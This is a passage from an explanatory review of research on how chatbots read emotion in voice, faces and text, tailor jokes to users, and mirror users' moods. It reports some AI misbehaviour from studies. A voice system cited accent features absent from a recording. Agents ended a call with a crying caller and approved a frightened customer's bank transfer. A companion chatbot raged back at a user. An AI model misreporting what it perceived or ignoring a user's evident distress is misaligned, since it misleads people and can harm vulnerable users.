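"Neutral" was the correct answer for every one of those transcripts, which makes the 96.6% less impressive. With the audio, the correct answer was the emotion in the voice, and Gemini identified it about a third of the time. That is twice the score for always choosing the most common emotion, so the model did get some information from the voice. Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, scored 34.0% on the same audio but only 19.8% when the researchers added the transcript. The neutral words seem to have pulled its answers towards "neutral".

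The models put a large share of the sarcastic clips under "ridicule" or "frustration", so they apparently detected that the speaker didn't mean the words literally. But they were poor at telling whether the sarcastic speaker was angry, disgusted or sad. A chatbot with the same weakness might recognise "great, third rejection today" as sarcasm but be unable to judge whether to joke back.

All five models did badly on laughs and sighs without words, scoring between 15.7% and 22.7%. The clips in LISTEN last 3.5 seconds on average and come without any earlier conversation, so a chatbot in a real exchange would have more evidence, though much of it would be words.

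### Is the cue lost, or left unused?

A model might fail these tests because its encoder loses the emotional cue while converting the sound, or because the cue reaches the language model but has too little effect on the answer. A better encoder could help only with the first problem.

Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, traced tone of voice through several open models. They used recordings of four speakers saying the same sentences in seven styles: confused, happy, sad, laughing, whispering, carefully enunciated and ordinary. They then trained probes to identify the style from the activity in each layer. In the later layers of the encoders, the probes were right 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. When the researchers asked three of the models to describe the speaker's tone, Qwen2-Audio was right 20% of the time, Chroma 23% and Qwen2.5-Omni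 54%.

To find out what the answers depended on instead, they calculated a leakage ratio:

leakage ratio = agreement with text ÷ (agreement with text + agreement with style)

"Agreement" here is normalised mutual information. It is 0 if knowing which sentence the speaker said does not help predict the model's answer, and 1 if the sentence and the answer determine each other. Agreement with the speaking style is measured on the same scale. A ratio near 1 means the model's description of the tone depends mostly on the words, and a ratio near 0 means it depends mostly on the voice.

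For Qwen2-Audio, the agreement was 0.2335 with the text and 0.0056 with the style:

0.2335 ÷ (0.2335 + 0.0056) = 0.977

For Qwen2.5-Omni, it was 0.1399 with the text and 0.3740 with the style:

0.1399 ÷ (0.1399 + 0.3740) = 0.272

Chroma's ratio was 0.844. For example, it described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including when the speaker was laughing or whispering. Qwen2.5-Omni gave different answers for the sad and whispered versions.

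The ratio is biased towards 1 because there are many more sentences than styles. Koduru and colleagues therefore sorted the sentences into seven groups by content and repeated the calculation. The ratios fell to 0.787 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.318 for Chroma and 0.020 for Qwen2.5-Omni. The models stayed in the same order, but Chroma went from depending mostly on words to depending mostly on voice, so its classification changes with how finely the sentences are grouped.

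A low ratio also doesn't mean the answers are correct. Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 94% of whispers and 85% of laughing speech, but only 30% of sad speech and 4% of confused speech. It was much better at naming an obvious manner of speaking than a mood. When a speaker read a weather forecast sadly, the model called the tone "sleepy", which fits a slow, quiet voice but would be a poor basis for choosing a joke.

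The cue disappeared at different points. In Qwen2-Audio, probes could still identify the style nearly 80% of the time in the last layer of the language model, even though the answers hardly reflected it. In Chroma, probe accuracy fell from 85% to about 58% where the sound entered the next part of the model, then partly recovered. Koduru and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's better answers to training it to produce speech as well as text. That is plausible, but Qwen2.5-Omni also differs from Qwen2-Audio in the component that connects the encoder to the language model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

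### What happens when researchers change the cue

As with text models, only a causal test can show that a model uses what a probe finds. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) ran one on four open models: Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5. The models had to tell questions from statements, or one emotion from another, in recordings with the same or nearly the same words.

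The researchers first measured how much each model gained from the voice. They gave it only the transcript, then the transcript with a written note about how the speaker sounded, and then the audio. The score with the note served as a practical upper limit:

share used = (audio score − transcript score) ÷ (score with note − transcript score)

In the question test, DeSTA2.5's internal activity separated questions from statements perfectly, but the model answered "statement" for every clip unless a note gave the answer away.

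Across the four models, Peng and Nuchged could fairly test 11 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of them, the correct category was readable in the late layers of the language model, but the audio delivered only 0% to 59% of the gain from a written note. Phi-4's two results on emotion fit the other explanation, because its encoder had already lost much of the cue. In one test, Qwen2.5-Omni didn't represent the emotion clearly. In another, Audio Flamingo 3 used 92% of the available gain, so that result hardly counts as a failure.

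They then took a model's internal state just before it answered for one clip and inserted it at the same point for a second clip, in which the same speaker said matching words with a different emotion. On one emotion dataset, all 16 of these swaps moved the answers in the predicted direction. The difference between the two states came from the voice, so this is good evidence that the voice changes the model's internal state in a way that can affect its answer, although the effect is too weak in normal operation.

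The researchers also pushed the models' activity directly towards a chosen emotion. In one test, this raised the share of angry clips that Qwen2.5-Omni recognised from 37% to 100%. But a push that strong can make a model give the same answer for clips from the opposite category. It works more like a bias towards answering "angry" than an improvement in recognising anger, and developers couldn't simply build it into a chatbot.

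On balance, these experiments suggest that the language model usually receives the cue but underuses it. They tested small open models that answer in text, and Peng and Nuchged leave open whether the same is true of models that also speak.

### Four commercial voice systems

In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four systems that speak. Two came from Alibaba (Qwen3.5 Omni Flash and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus), one from Google (Gemini 3.1 Flash Live) and one from OpenAI (GPT Realtime 2). Each system played an agent on the phone, and a synthetic voice played the caller. The caller said everything was fine while crying, authorised a bank transfer in a frightened voice, or agreed to volunteer in a mocking one. Five people confirmed they could hear the intended emotion in the opening clips.

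In 59 of 60 emotional calls, the systems went by the words, and the caller's voice didn't change the outcome. As emergency dispatchers, all four systems ended the call with the crying person in all five runs. As bank agents, they approved the frightened customer's transfer in 19 of 20 runs. As recruiters for a food drive, they signed up the sarcastic caller every time, although they had instructions to listen for whether a caller who agreed was actually willing.

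Yet three of the four systems could usually identify the emotion when asked about it directly. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus answered correctly in all 20 runs for each emotional clip, and never reported the emotion in the matching calm or sincere clip. A language model given only the transcripts almost never detected distress or fear, so the systems must have used the voice. The fourth system, Omni Flash, called the sincere volunteer sarcastic in all 20 runs and the sarcastic one sarcastic in only four.

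Extra instructions helped in one situation. When the researchers told the bank agents not to approve a transfer on words alone if the customer sounded under pressure, Gemini referred the frightened customer to other staff in all five runs, and GPT Realtime 2 did so in four. A similar instruction kept the emergency line open in only one run out of 20. The systems mentioned the caller's distress more often but usually still ended the call. A chatbot may therefore remark that a user sounds upset without changing what it does.

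The test used only three scenarios, each with one opening clip per tone of voice, so 59 out of 60 shows that the systems were consistent but doesn't measure how often they would fail in general. A bank agent also has a reason to go by what the customer says, and a chatbot choosing a joke doesn't. Still, it would be odd if tone strongly affected jokes but had almost no effect on an emergency call.

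The study also found that a system's description of a voice doesn't always reflect what it detected. When an Australian voice read a passage about Italy, GPT Realtime 2 identified the accent as Italian and cited pronunciation features that weren't in the recording. EVI's remark that Ryan Morrison sounded "peckish" could likewise have had no basis in his voice.

EchoMind, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, tests how models reply when the transcript stays the same and only the vocal style changes. According to the summary in *TASTE2*, models could perceive a vocal cue without adapting their response to it, which agrees with the results from the phone calls.

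### Are newer models better?

The most direct comparison between model generations involves Gemini. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, made two recordings of each of 189 messages, with the same words but different emotions. They wrote a suitable reply to each version, then gave models one recording and asked which of the two replies fitted it. A chatbot that has to suit its answer to a speaker's voice faces a similar task, but it has to write the reply rather than choose one.

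Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly 55% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling the models to focus on emotion and prosody raised their scores to 65% and 60%. When they were given both recordings and both replies and only had to match them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 84% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 81%. The newer model was slightly ahead each time, but with so few messages, gaps this small could be chance. OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 54% with one recording and 57% with both.

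The difference in results between one recording and two is more informative than the difference between model generations. When the model gets both versions, the words are identical, so it can only tell them apart by the voice. A real user supplies only one version, so the chatbot would have to notice that "third rejection today" sounds flat without a cheerful version to compare it with.

The task itself may be partly why the questions are difficult. The five people who tried a sample of the single-recording questions scored from 62% to 100%, so even human listeners didn't always agree on which reply fitted the voice.

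None of these studies tested GPT-Live. It listens continuously and can react while a voice is still changing, which might help it use prosody. But the experiments on open models suggest that access to the sound is rarely the main obstacle, and a full-duplex design mostly improves access and timing.

### How Aura reads a face during a reply

GPT-Live launched without video support, but other systems use a camera, such as Emma and ETH Zürich's research system Aura. *Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) explains how the system uses a webcam image to adjust its reply. Aura answers factual questions and doesn't try to be funny, but a chatbot that adapted its jokes to a smile or a frown would need similar technology.

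A neural network takes a short series of webcam frames and assigns probabilities to a neutral face and six emotions, such as happiness and anger. Aura converts these into four states more relevant to someone reading an explanation: engaged, confused, frustrated and bored. The researchers adjusted the conversion using videos labeled with those states. Aura also smooths the results over time so that a blink doesn't register as a change of mood.

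The system then updates its estimate with a version of Bayes' rule that allows for the user's state to change:

P(state now | face) ∝ P(face | state now) × sum over earlier states of [P(state now | earlier state, last action) × P(earlier state)]

In a simplified example with invented numbers and only two states, Aura starts with a 70% probability that the user is engaged and a 30% probability that they are confused. Between observations, an engaged user has a 10% chance of becoming confused, and a confused one has a 20% chance of becoming engaged. Before the next image, the probability of confusion is therefore 31%. If that image shows an expression that is three times as likely from a confused person as from an engaged one, the probability rises to 57%. Another such image raises it to 75%.

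Aura weighs these probabilities against the likely benefit of each available action. It can give an example, offer an analogy, simplify the language, summarise, acknowledge frustration or leave the reply alone. To carry out an action, it switches to a small add-on that adjusts the language model's style. It switches only between sentences and waits at least three seconds before switching again.

The probabilities in Aura's version of this formula come from about 25,000 conversations that GPT-4o invented, because the researchers lacked enough long recordings of real users. Aura's predictions of how a confused person will react to an example therefore depend partly on how GPT-4o portrayed such reactions.

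### Did reading the face help?

Schuchert and Holz had 20 people use Aura, GPT-4o and the plain Llama 3 model that Aura is built on to learn to tell apart commonly confused concepts, in subjects from statistics to typography. They spent an average of 73 seconds in conversation with Aura, 93 with GPT-4o and 100 with Llama 3. They then scored around 90% on the questions with all three.

Participants also rated their own understanding before and after each task. Their average gain, as a share of the largest gain possible, was 0.59 with Aura, 0.54 with GPT-4o and 0.41 with Llama 3. Aura's lead over Llama 3 was statistically significant, but the overall difference among the three systems was not. Differences in frustration and confusion were not significant either. Eleven of the 20 participants ranked Aura first.

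It isn't clear how much the camera contributed. Participants praised Aura for being concise, and giving everyone shorter or simpler explanations might have saved as much time. Schuchert and Holz argue that removing any part of Aura turns it back into the plain model. But the control that the IT-support study lacked would work here too. Aura would change its style in the same ways, but in response to a recording of another participant's face.

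No participant noticed the style change in the middle of a reply. Aura may therefore have adapted to people's faces without their sensing that it had read their mood, the reverse of what happened in Morrison's conversation with EVI.

### Does a face show what someone feels?

Aura's evaluation doesn't address the more basic question of whether facial movements reveal emotions. Schuchert and Holz cite a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues that challenges the idea that they do. On this view, expressions vary with culture and situation and don't directly show what a person feels. Someone may frown because they are annoyed, concentrating or squinting in the sun. Faces are even harder to read when they move less than average, for instance because of facial paralysis.

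If that is right, a more accurate classifier won't solve the problem, because it could identify every frown correctly and still mislabel the feeling behind many of them.

Schuchert and Holz accept much of this but reply that an unreliable sign can still be useful. They treat the face as noisy evidence, so Aura keeps a set of probabilities and acts only when a signal persists. They also cite research in which facial signals during a task correlated with people's satisfaction afterwards. That correlation is compatible with Barrett's objection because it only requires expressions to be informative on average.

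A chatbot's response to a facial expression should depend on how informative the expression is. Suppose that 20% of readers are frustrated at some point in an explanation, and that 40% of frustrated readers frown, compared with 20% of the others. A frown then raises the probability of frustration from 20% to 33%. That might justify making the next sentence slightly simpler, since a wrong guess would do little harm. It wouldn't justify telling the reader that they seem frustrated, because the chatbot would be wrong two times out of three.

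Watching for longer only helps with some errors. Smoothing removes errors caused by a blink or a passing shadow, but not those caused by a habit, such as frowning while reading. Because the update rule treats each new image as fresh evidence, repeated images of a habitual frown could push the estimate further and further toward a bad mood. A system could reduce this error by first learning each user's usual expression, just as "lol" is less informative when someone is known to type it all the time.

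Another reply is that a chatbot can use the conversation as well as the face, and can record which sentence was on the screen when the expression changed. A frown that appears at an unfamiliar term is better evidence of confusion than the same frown in a photograph. A smile just after a punchline is decent evidence of amusement, although people also smile out of politeness or because someone else has walked into the room.

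## How does a reply become a joke that suits the user?

After a chatbot has estimated whether the person with the regex is hurt or amused, it still has to come up with a joke that suits that person at that moment.

### What a fitting joke needs

Most jokes depend on incongruity, a clash between what listeners expect and what they get. In 1972 the psychologist Jerry Suls proposed that people understand a joke by first noticing the clash, then finding another reading that makes sense of it. If they can't find one, the clash just confuses them. *A funny companion* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) illustrates this with a pun: "A bicycle cannot stand on its own because it is two-tired." The listener first hears that the bicycle is exhausted, which is absurd, then remembers that it has two tyres.

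The joke also needs a target that won't hurt the user. According to Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren's benign violation theory, people laugh when something seems wrong and harmless at the same time. What counts as harmless depends on the listener. A joke about the third rejection might amuse someone who is collecting rejections for a bet, but hurt someone who had already told their mum to expect good news. Timing matters too. The second person might joke about it next month, and anyone with a deadline would probably rather have the regex before the joke.

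People also differ in the kinds of humour they use. In 2003, the psychologist Rod Martin and his colleagues published a questionnaire that distinguishes four styles. People use affiliative humour to bond with others, and self-enhancing humour to cope with their troubles by finding the funny side. They use aggressive humour at other people's expense and self-defeating humour at their own.

"Third rejection today lol" could be self-enhancing humour, where the writer copes by treating the rejections as absurd, or self-defeating humour, where they run themselves down. The difference matters for humour support, the linguist Jennifer Hay's term for the ways listeners back up a joke, such as laughing or adding another. Adding to the joke keeps the writer company if they are coping, but amounts to agreeing with them if they are running themselves down. A close friend could often tell which it was,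 but a chatbot has only the message and whatever came before it to go on.

### How a model can joke without a plan

A language model doesn't need the aim of cheering someone up to produce a fitting joke. In the text it learned from, people often answered jokes with jokes and bad news with sympathy, so a joking message makes a joking reply more likely. If the model also has an estimate of the user's mood, that can change the odds further:

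P(joke | messages) = sum over moods of [P(joke | mood) × P(mood | messages)]

Suppose people reply with a joke to 60% of messages from amused writers, 20% from resigned writers and 5% from hurt writers. These numbers are invented, like the mood probabilities in the earlier example. Combining them with those probabilities gives a 24% chance of a joke in reply to the regex message alone. The chance would be 14% if the user had earlier mentioned telling their mum, and 48% if they had mentioned the bet with their flatmate.

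A model might also produce the joke without estimating the user's mood, because "lol" directly makes a playful reply more likely. The user would see the same joke either way.

Earlier messages can supply the material for a joke as well as affect how likely one is. Comedians call it a callback when a joke refers to something from earlier in the act. *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well chatbots adapt to a user's preferences, uses the word for any personal detail that a chatbot brings up again. In its example, a user has mentioned that his wife Sarah is looking for a job. The best reply later asks about Sarah by name and about her job search. "Hey, how's your wife?" scores poorly, and asking about "Sandra" scores lowest.

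A chatbot that remembers more details about a user doesn't always use them better. In one test, Alibaba's model Qwen3 recalled 43 facts per user with 93% accuracy, while DeepSeek R1 recalled only 17 with 86% accuracy. Yet the simulated users rated DeepSeek's replies as more likeable and its humour as a better fit.

Developers and users can also change how often a model jokes. Developers can train it on replies in the voice of a witty character, or use preference training to favour or discourage jokes. Preference training adjusts a model towards the answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate higher. Users can often write "be sarcastic" or "no jokes, please" in a chatbot's settings. Like a stored note, this instruction becomes part of the text that the model works from. But making a model joke more often with everyone doesn't make its jokes better timed.

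A running summary of the user's tastes could be more selective. Rahman and colleagues had models update a short profile of the user's preferences, such as humour, directness and length, after each exchange. GPT-5's overall likeability score rose from 3.94 to 4.06 out of 5 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 3.83 to 3.91, but the other three models didn't improve. The score combines seven qualities, so the gains may not have come from better jokes.

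### Three replies to the regex message

Suppose the user's regex should recognise email addresses but rejects all of them. If the user had mentioned the bet, the chatbot might reply, "Three down, two to go. Your regex was rejecting every email address too, but I doubt your flatmate will count those. Here's a version that accepts them."

The joke counts a software fault as an entry in the contest. That makes sense because a regex does reject text, and the joke makes fun of the code rather than the user. But the user may have made the bet to make a miserable job search bearable. In that case, the chatbot has just kept score of their failures, and they may find it awkward to object because they made the first joke.

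For someone who seems hurt, a better reply might be, "Three in one day is a lot, especially when you really thought you'd got this one. The regex was missing a backslash. Here's the fixed version." Mentioning the user's mum would be an accurate callback, but the reply leaves her out because the user may be dreading that conversation. If the user is amused, the reply is dull and a little condescending. They made a joke and got concern, and may feel they have to explain that they're fine.

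When the mood is unclear, the chatbot could try, "Ugh, three. At least the regex had a clear reason for rejecting everything: a missing backslash. Fixed below." An amused user can build on this and a hurt one can ignore it, though the first may find it feeble and the second may find it glib. The joke also slightly validates the user by hinting that the people who rejected them had no clear reason, which the chatbot has no evidence for.

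The choice depends on the cost of a mistake as well as the likeliest mood. Suppose a joke that lands is worth one point and a joke that misfires costs two. With a probability p of landing, the joke is worth making only if

p − 2 × (1 − p) > 0

which means that p has to be more than two-thirds. If only amused users would welcome the joke about the bet, it just clears that bar, because the user who mentioned the bet is amused with a probability of 70%. Without the bet, that probability is 17%, and a joke that bold would be a bad gamble. The milder joke about the backslash gains less when it works, but it also does less damage when it doesn't.

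### Measuring whether a joke fits

LikeBench comes closest to measuring humour fit, which is how well a joke suits the user's style, mood and situation. Rahman and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 50 fictional users and then play them. Each user had a preferred way of talking and a description covering 35 personality traits, including Martin's four humour styles. Five models each talked with every user for ten sessions of five exchanges, and had to learn the user's preferences from the conversation alone. After each reply, the simulated user rated it from 1 to 5 on up to seven qualities, one of which was humour fit.

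In one example from the scoring guide, a sarcastic user asks if the chatbot can believe that Amazon gives its employees free coffee but no free food. The reply that gets a 5 suggests the coffee must come from the Amazon jungle, then adds a mock proverb about working late. A joke that the food budget is paying for Jeff Bezos's next space trip gets a 4. Saying that companies have weird priorities gets a 3, because it is playful but not sarcastic. An earnest explanation that coffee is cost-effective gets a 2, and a bland remark that each company has its own policy gets a 1.

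The order makes sense at the lower end, but many people would probably find the Bezos joke funnier than the jungle joke. The example also covers only a user who wants a joke. Under the guide, joking is a poor fit for users who don't.

The models' average scores are below, along with their scores for emotional adaptation, or how well a reply's tone suits the user's emotional state.

| Model | Humour fit | Emotional adaptation |
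|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.79 | 3.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.79 | 3.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.46 | 3.72 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.32 | 3.30 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.64 | 3.05 |

Across the five models, humour fit had the lowest average of the seven qualities, at 3.40, though formality and length were almost as low. More conversation didn't reliably improve the scores. Every model's overall score rose over the first three sessions, then fell over the next three, when the conversations became more emotional and contained more distractions.

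GPT-5 apparently lost marks on humour because it tended to introduce jokes as a session went on, even with users who disliked them. Rahman and colleagues point out that a real person might warm to the jokes, whereas the simulated users' tastes never changed. But a real person might also get increasingly annoyed, and tests on users with fixed tastes can't show which is more likely.

The humour score mostly reflects a user's lasting taste, and mood is scored separately. Someone who loves sarcasm may not want any on the day of a third rejection, so a sarcastic joke might score well for humour and badly for mood. The ratings also come from a model simulating a person. Rahman and colleagues reviewed five users' conversations by hand and report strong agreement with the scores, but give no figure. They also found no sign that Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured its own replies, since it came fourth out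 of five, though its scores could still be inflated.

### Measuring only whether a joke is funny

*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) compared models' choices with those of real people, using records from an online version of Cards Against Humanity. In this party game, players fill the blank in a sentence with a rude or absurd phrase. In each recorded round, one player had picked the funniest of ten cards. The researchers gave 4,947 of these rounds to five models, twice each, with the cards in a different order the second time.

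The models picked the same card as the player in 13% to 18% of rounds, compared with 10% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, and GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worst. A simple rule that ignored the sentence and always chose the card that had won most often in other games did better than any of the models, matching the player 19% of the time.

Each round records only one player's choice, so we can't tell how often two people would have agreed. If people often disagree with each other, 18% is less of a failure than it sounds. But the models agreed with one another in 21% to 45% of rounds, which suggests that they share a taste in jokes that differs from the players'. All five chose cards about bodies and bodily functions more often than the players did, though only slightly in GPT-5.2's case. Some also favoured certain positions in the list, which have nothing to do with humour. DeepSeek,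 for example, often chose the third card.

This study measures agreement about what is funny, not how well a joke suits a particular person. The models had no information about the players, so they couldn't tailor a joke to any of them. A chatbot that has seen a user's own jokes might do better, but with a new user it has little to rely on except its default preferences in humour.

Ajayi and Mitra (2026) argue in *HumorGen* that language models have trouble writing jokes because training rewards accurate prediction, while a joke needs an ending the audience didn't expect. They cite a 2023 study in which 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT repeated just 25 templates.

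A model that learns to predict text can still produce surprising jokes. The training text contains jokes, and a model will predict their endings better if it gives odd endings a higher probability once a joke has begun. The stale punchlines may have more to do with how chatbots select words, since the most likely continuation of a joke is often one that people have heard before. Preference training could add to the problem if it favours safe answers.

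Ajayi and Mitra's own experiment supports this second explanation. They had larger models write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, in the voices of six comic characters based on theories of humour. The cynic, for example, draws on the theory that people laugh from a sense of superiority, and the neurotic on the theory that laughter releases tension. Another model ranked the jokes, and the researchers used ordinary next-token prediction to train a small model on the ten best for each prompt. On 400 new prompts, the small model came third out of 15, ahead of much larger ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Further training on pairs of better and worse jokes didn't improve it.

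That ranking also came from language models. The main judge was the same model that had selected the training jokes, so the small model may have learned to produce jokes that this judge rates highly. A second judge produced a similar ranking, but that judge was from the same family as one of the models that had generated the jokes.

The judges chose the funnier of two jokes without any user in mind, so HumorGen also measures only funniness. A reply can be a poor joke and still suit the user. The line about the missing backslash would lose most joke contests, but it might be the right thing to say to someone whose mood is unclear.

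### When a laughing user gets a flat reply

A chatbot can fail at humour support without attempting a joke. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested how voice models respond to users whose words and voices convey an emotion or attitude. In one recording, a user laughs and says their stomach hurts because the class monitor's speech was so funny. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio replied, "A good speech can leave a deep impression." A friend would have laughed too, or asked what the monitor had said.

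The user said "so funny" and "haha", so a transcript alone would have shown the mood, and the model could have done better without hearing the laughter. It stayed on the subject of speeches but didn't respond to the invitation to share the joke. In another case, the user laughed and called a cat drawing cute, and the model made a general remark about the innocence and creativity of children's paintings.

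Sarcasm caused a different mistake. A user said, "Look at what you've done, truly 'perfect' isn't it?" in a sarcastic voice, and the model replied that it was glad the user thought it was good. The user's tone of voice would have helped the model recognize the sarcasm, although the wording is also a clue.

Liu and colleagues reviewed the model's replies to 190 Chinese recordings of this kind and counted 67 failures. They attributed 43.3% of these to ignoring cues in the voice. The rest included stock replies, misunderstandings of what the user wanted, and cases where the model responded as if the user were talking to someone else. The recordings were synthetic, and the researchers examined only one model's failures in this way, so the rate could be quite different for newer models or real conversations.

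### How do people take jokes from an AI?

Even a well-judged joke might fail to amuse people who don't want jokes from a machine. Rao and colleagues tested this using EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They analysed data from 57 native Mandarin speakers aged 18 to 35. Some believed a chatbot was sending them jokes and others believed a person was, but a program controlled by the experimenter showed both groups the same 90 puns. To make the deception convincing, the researchers first had the chatbot group talk to a real chatbot for three minutes.

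Each pun ended with a familiar four-character phrase. One set-up described a turtle's heart as shaped like an arrow, and the punchline was an idiom about longing to return home. The idiom mentions a heart and an arrow, and its word for "return" sounds like the Mandarin word for "turtle". In a control version, the set-up led to the same idiom with its usual meaning. Participants had up to ten seconds to guess the ending, then saw it and rated how funny it was from 1 to 5.

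On average, participants rated the puns 3.33 and the controls 1.54. Believing that a joke came from a chatbot didn't make it less funny. The puns outscored the controls by 1.94 points in the chatbot group and 1.63 in the human group, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.088).

The EEG recordings did differ between the two groups. The N400 is a dip in the signal around 400 milliseconds after a word, and it is deeper when the word is hard to fit with what came before. Compared with the controls, the puns deepened it by 1.31 microvolts when participants thought a person was joking, but by only 0.26 when they thought it was a chatbot. The puns had a much larger effect on the late positive potential, a later signal linked to emotion and evaluation, in the chatbot group (2.68 microvolts) than in the human group (0.27).

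Rao and colleagues suggest people expect less sense from a chatbot, so they put less effort into working out the clash and are surprised when the joke succeeds. The later signal was stronger for jokes participants found funnier, which suggests that enjoyment contributes to it. But novelty and surprise can also strengthen it, so a larger signal doesn't mean participants enjoyed the chatbot's jokes more. Some of the difference may also come from the guessing task. The main analysis left out correct guesses, so participants were often learning that they had guessed wrong, and they may have cared more about being wrong when they thought a person had set the puzzle.

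Sympathy seems to depend more on its source than a joke does. Rao and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Yin and others in which people felt heard more often by an AI's replies than by a human's when they didn't know who had written them. When the replies were labelled, people preferred the human ones. In 2021, Bower and Steyvers labelled identical jokes as written by a human or an AI, and the ratings were similar. The hurt user may therefore value the sympathetic reply less because it came from a machine, while the joke about the bet may lose very little.

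Rao and colleagues varied who seemed to be telling the joke but not the listener's mood, and none of the other studies varied both a real person's mood and a chatbot's humour. An experiment could put some participants in a good mood and others in a bad one, have them all send the regex message, and randomly give each a plain or a joking reply. If the joke's appeal depends on mood, the gap between the ratings of the joking and plain replies should differ between the two groups.

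## Do chatbots mirror the user's mood?

Suppose the regex still doesn't work, and the user types, "STILL BROKEN. are you even reading what i send you". A chatbot could mirror the user's anger with "Ugh, this is infuriating!" It could reply calmly, "You're right, I missed the plus sign. This version accepts it." Or it could write "yep my bad, try this one", which copies the user's casual typing but not the anger.

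The calm reply may account for the user's mood as much as the angry one does, and most people would probably prefer it, but it doesn't mirror that mood. The casual reply copies the user's typing, which may be the first thing the user notices, but it doesn't mirror their mood either.

Test designers disagree about how much credit mirroring deserves. The LikeBench scoring guide by Rahman and colleagues gives top marks for "perfect emotional mirroring" when a user announces that they got into MIT. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) requires only a tone that suits the user's state. For an angry user, it recommends an understanding but calm tone and counts overly lighthearted humour as a mismatch. The disagreement may come from the examples, since people usually want others to share their excitement about good news but rarely want anger in return when they complain.

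### Measuring mirroring from pairs of messages

To measure emotional mirroring, researchers pair each user message with the reply that follows and have a classifier label the emotion in both. They then compare the number of matches with the number they would expect if the two emotions were unrelated. Without this comparison, a chatbot that is joyful in 80% of its replies, whatever the user's mood, would seem to mirror 80% of joyful messages.

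Cramér's V summarises the comparison for all the emotions at once:

V = √[χ² ÷ (number of pairs × (number of emotions − 1))]

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the actual counts are from the expected ones. V is 0 if the user's emotion doesn't help predict the emotion in the reply, and 1 if each user emotion always gets its own emotion in response. But V would also be 1 if angry messages always got sad replies and sad messages always got joyful ones, so researchers have to check separately whether the emotions match.

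The same counts can show when a chatbot replies with a different emotion, such as optimism in answer to sadness. Human judges have to decide whether that reply suits the user. The classifier also uses only the words of the message. If it labels "Third rejection today lol" as joy, a playful reply will count as mirroring even if the writer was hurt.

For surface style, a common measure compares a feature of the two messages, such as their length:

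match = 1 − |a − b| ÷ (a + b)

The original regex message has 10 words, so a 10-word reply would score 1 and a 30-word reply would score 0.5. The formula also works for the share of function words, such as pronouns and articles.

In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) applied these measures to 16 open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They had a model replace one of the two speakers partway through written dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, then compared its reply with the original speaker's and with a random line from elsewhere.

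The models matched the length of the previous message significantly better than random lines did in 81% of comparisons, and better than the original speakers did in 62.5%. Versions trained to follow instructions, which are closer to the chatbots people use, generally copied less than versions trained only to predict text. However, they repeated names from the previous message more often than people did.

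### Mirroring in companion chats

In *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), Chu, Gerard and colleagues looked for emotional mirroring in real conversations with companion chatbots. They collected posts from January 2022 to December 2023 on nine Reddit forums for users of Character.AI, Replika, Chai and similar apps. Of the 107,033 images users had uploaded, 39,554 showed a chatbot conversation. The researchers transcribed these with an image-reading model, which was about 90% accurate on a sample of 200.

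The researchers then used a classifier trained on labelled Reddit comments to score every message from 0 to 1 for anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise, joy, love and optimism. They kept the 17,822 conversations in which a user's message scored above 0.5 on at least one emotion. These conversations averaged 6.4 messages.

For all eight emotions, the chatbot's reply matched the main emotion of the user's message more often than expected by chance. Cramér's V was 0.18 overall and 0.23 for strongly emotional messages, so the user's emotion helped predict the reply's but left most of the variation unexplained.

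The researchers also checked how much a strong emotion from the user raised the same emotion in the reply, compared with the chatbot's average for that conversation:

| User's emotion | Rise in the reply |
|---|---|
| Joy | 0.084 |
| Love | 0.073 |
| Sadness | 0.052 |
| Optimism | 0.045 |
| Disgust | 0.037 |
| Surprise | 0.023 |
| Fear | 0.021 |
| Anger | 0.019 |

These are small changes on a scale from 0 to 1. Most messages score near zero on any given emotion and a few score high, so the figure for joy could mean roughly one extra strongly joyful reply in every 12. Chu and colleagues write that the results were significant for all eight emotions, but their table doesn't mark the rise for fear as significant, or the rise for surprise as significantly larger than the change in other emotions.

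Some replies also differed from the user's mood in a fitting way. When users were sad, the replies became more optimistic but less joyful, much as a comforting friend's might. Over whole conversations, the chatbots expressed less anger and disgust than the users. Calm wasn't one of the eight emotions, so a calm reply to an angry user would show up only as a lack of anger.

Some chatbots returned users' anger. When one user swore at a chatbot, it described itself as screaming in rage and demanded to know what the user's problem was. Role-play was one of the two main themes in the conversations, so an outburst like this may have been part of a role-play.

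The researchers then compared how the user's and the chatbot's emotions rose and fell over each conversation, allowing for a lag between them. The two sequences were more alike than sequences paired at random from different conversations (Cohen's d = 0.74, a fairly large difference). But in a romantic role-play, both sides may express love throughout without either responding to changes in the other's mood. The user can also pick up the chatbot's tone.

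Chu and colleagues compared chatbots' function words in emotional exchanges with those in the rest of the conversation and found no significant difference (p = 0.39). They conclude that the chatbots didn't match users' linguistic style. The result suggests that strong emotion didn't increase the matching, but the chatbots may have matched users' style equally well throughout. The test also didn't cover stretched words or missing capitals, so it may not contradict Rocha's examples of Replika copying "yesssss" and casual lower case.

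### What happens when users choose the examples

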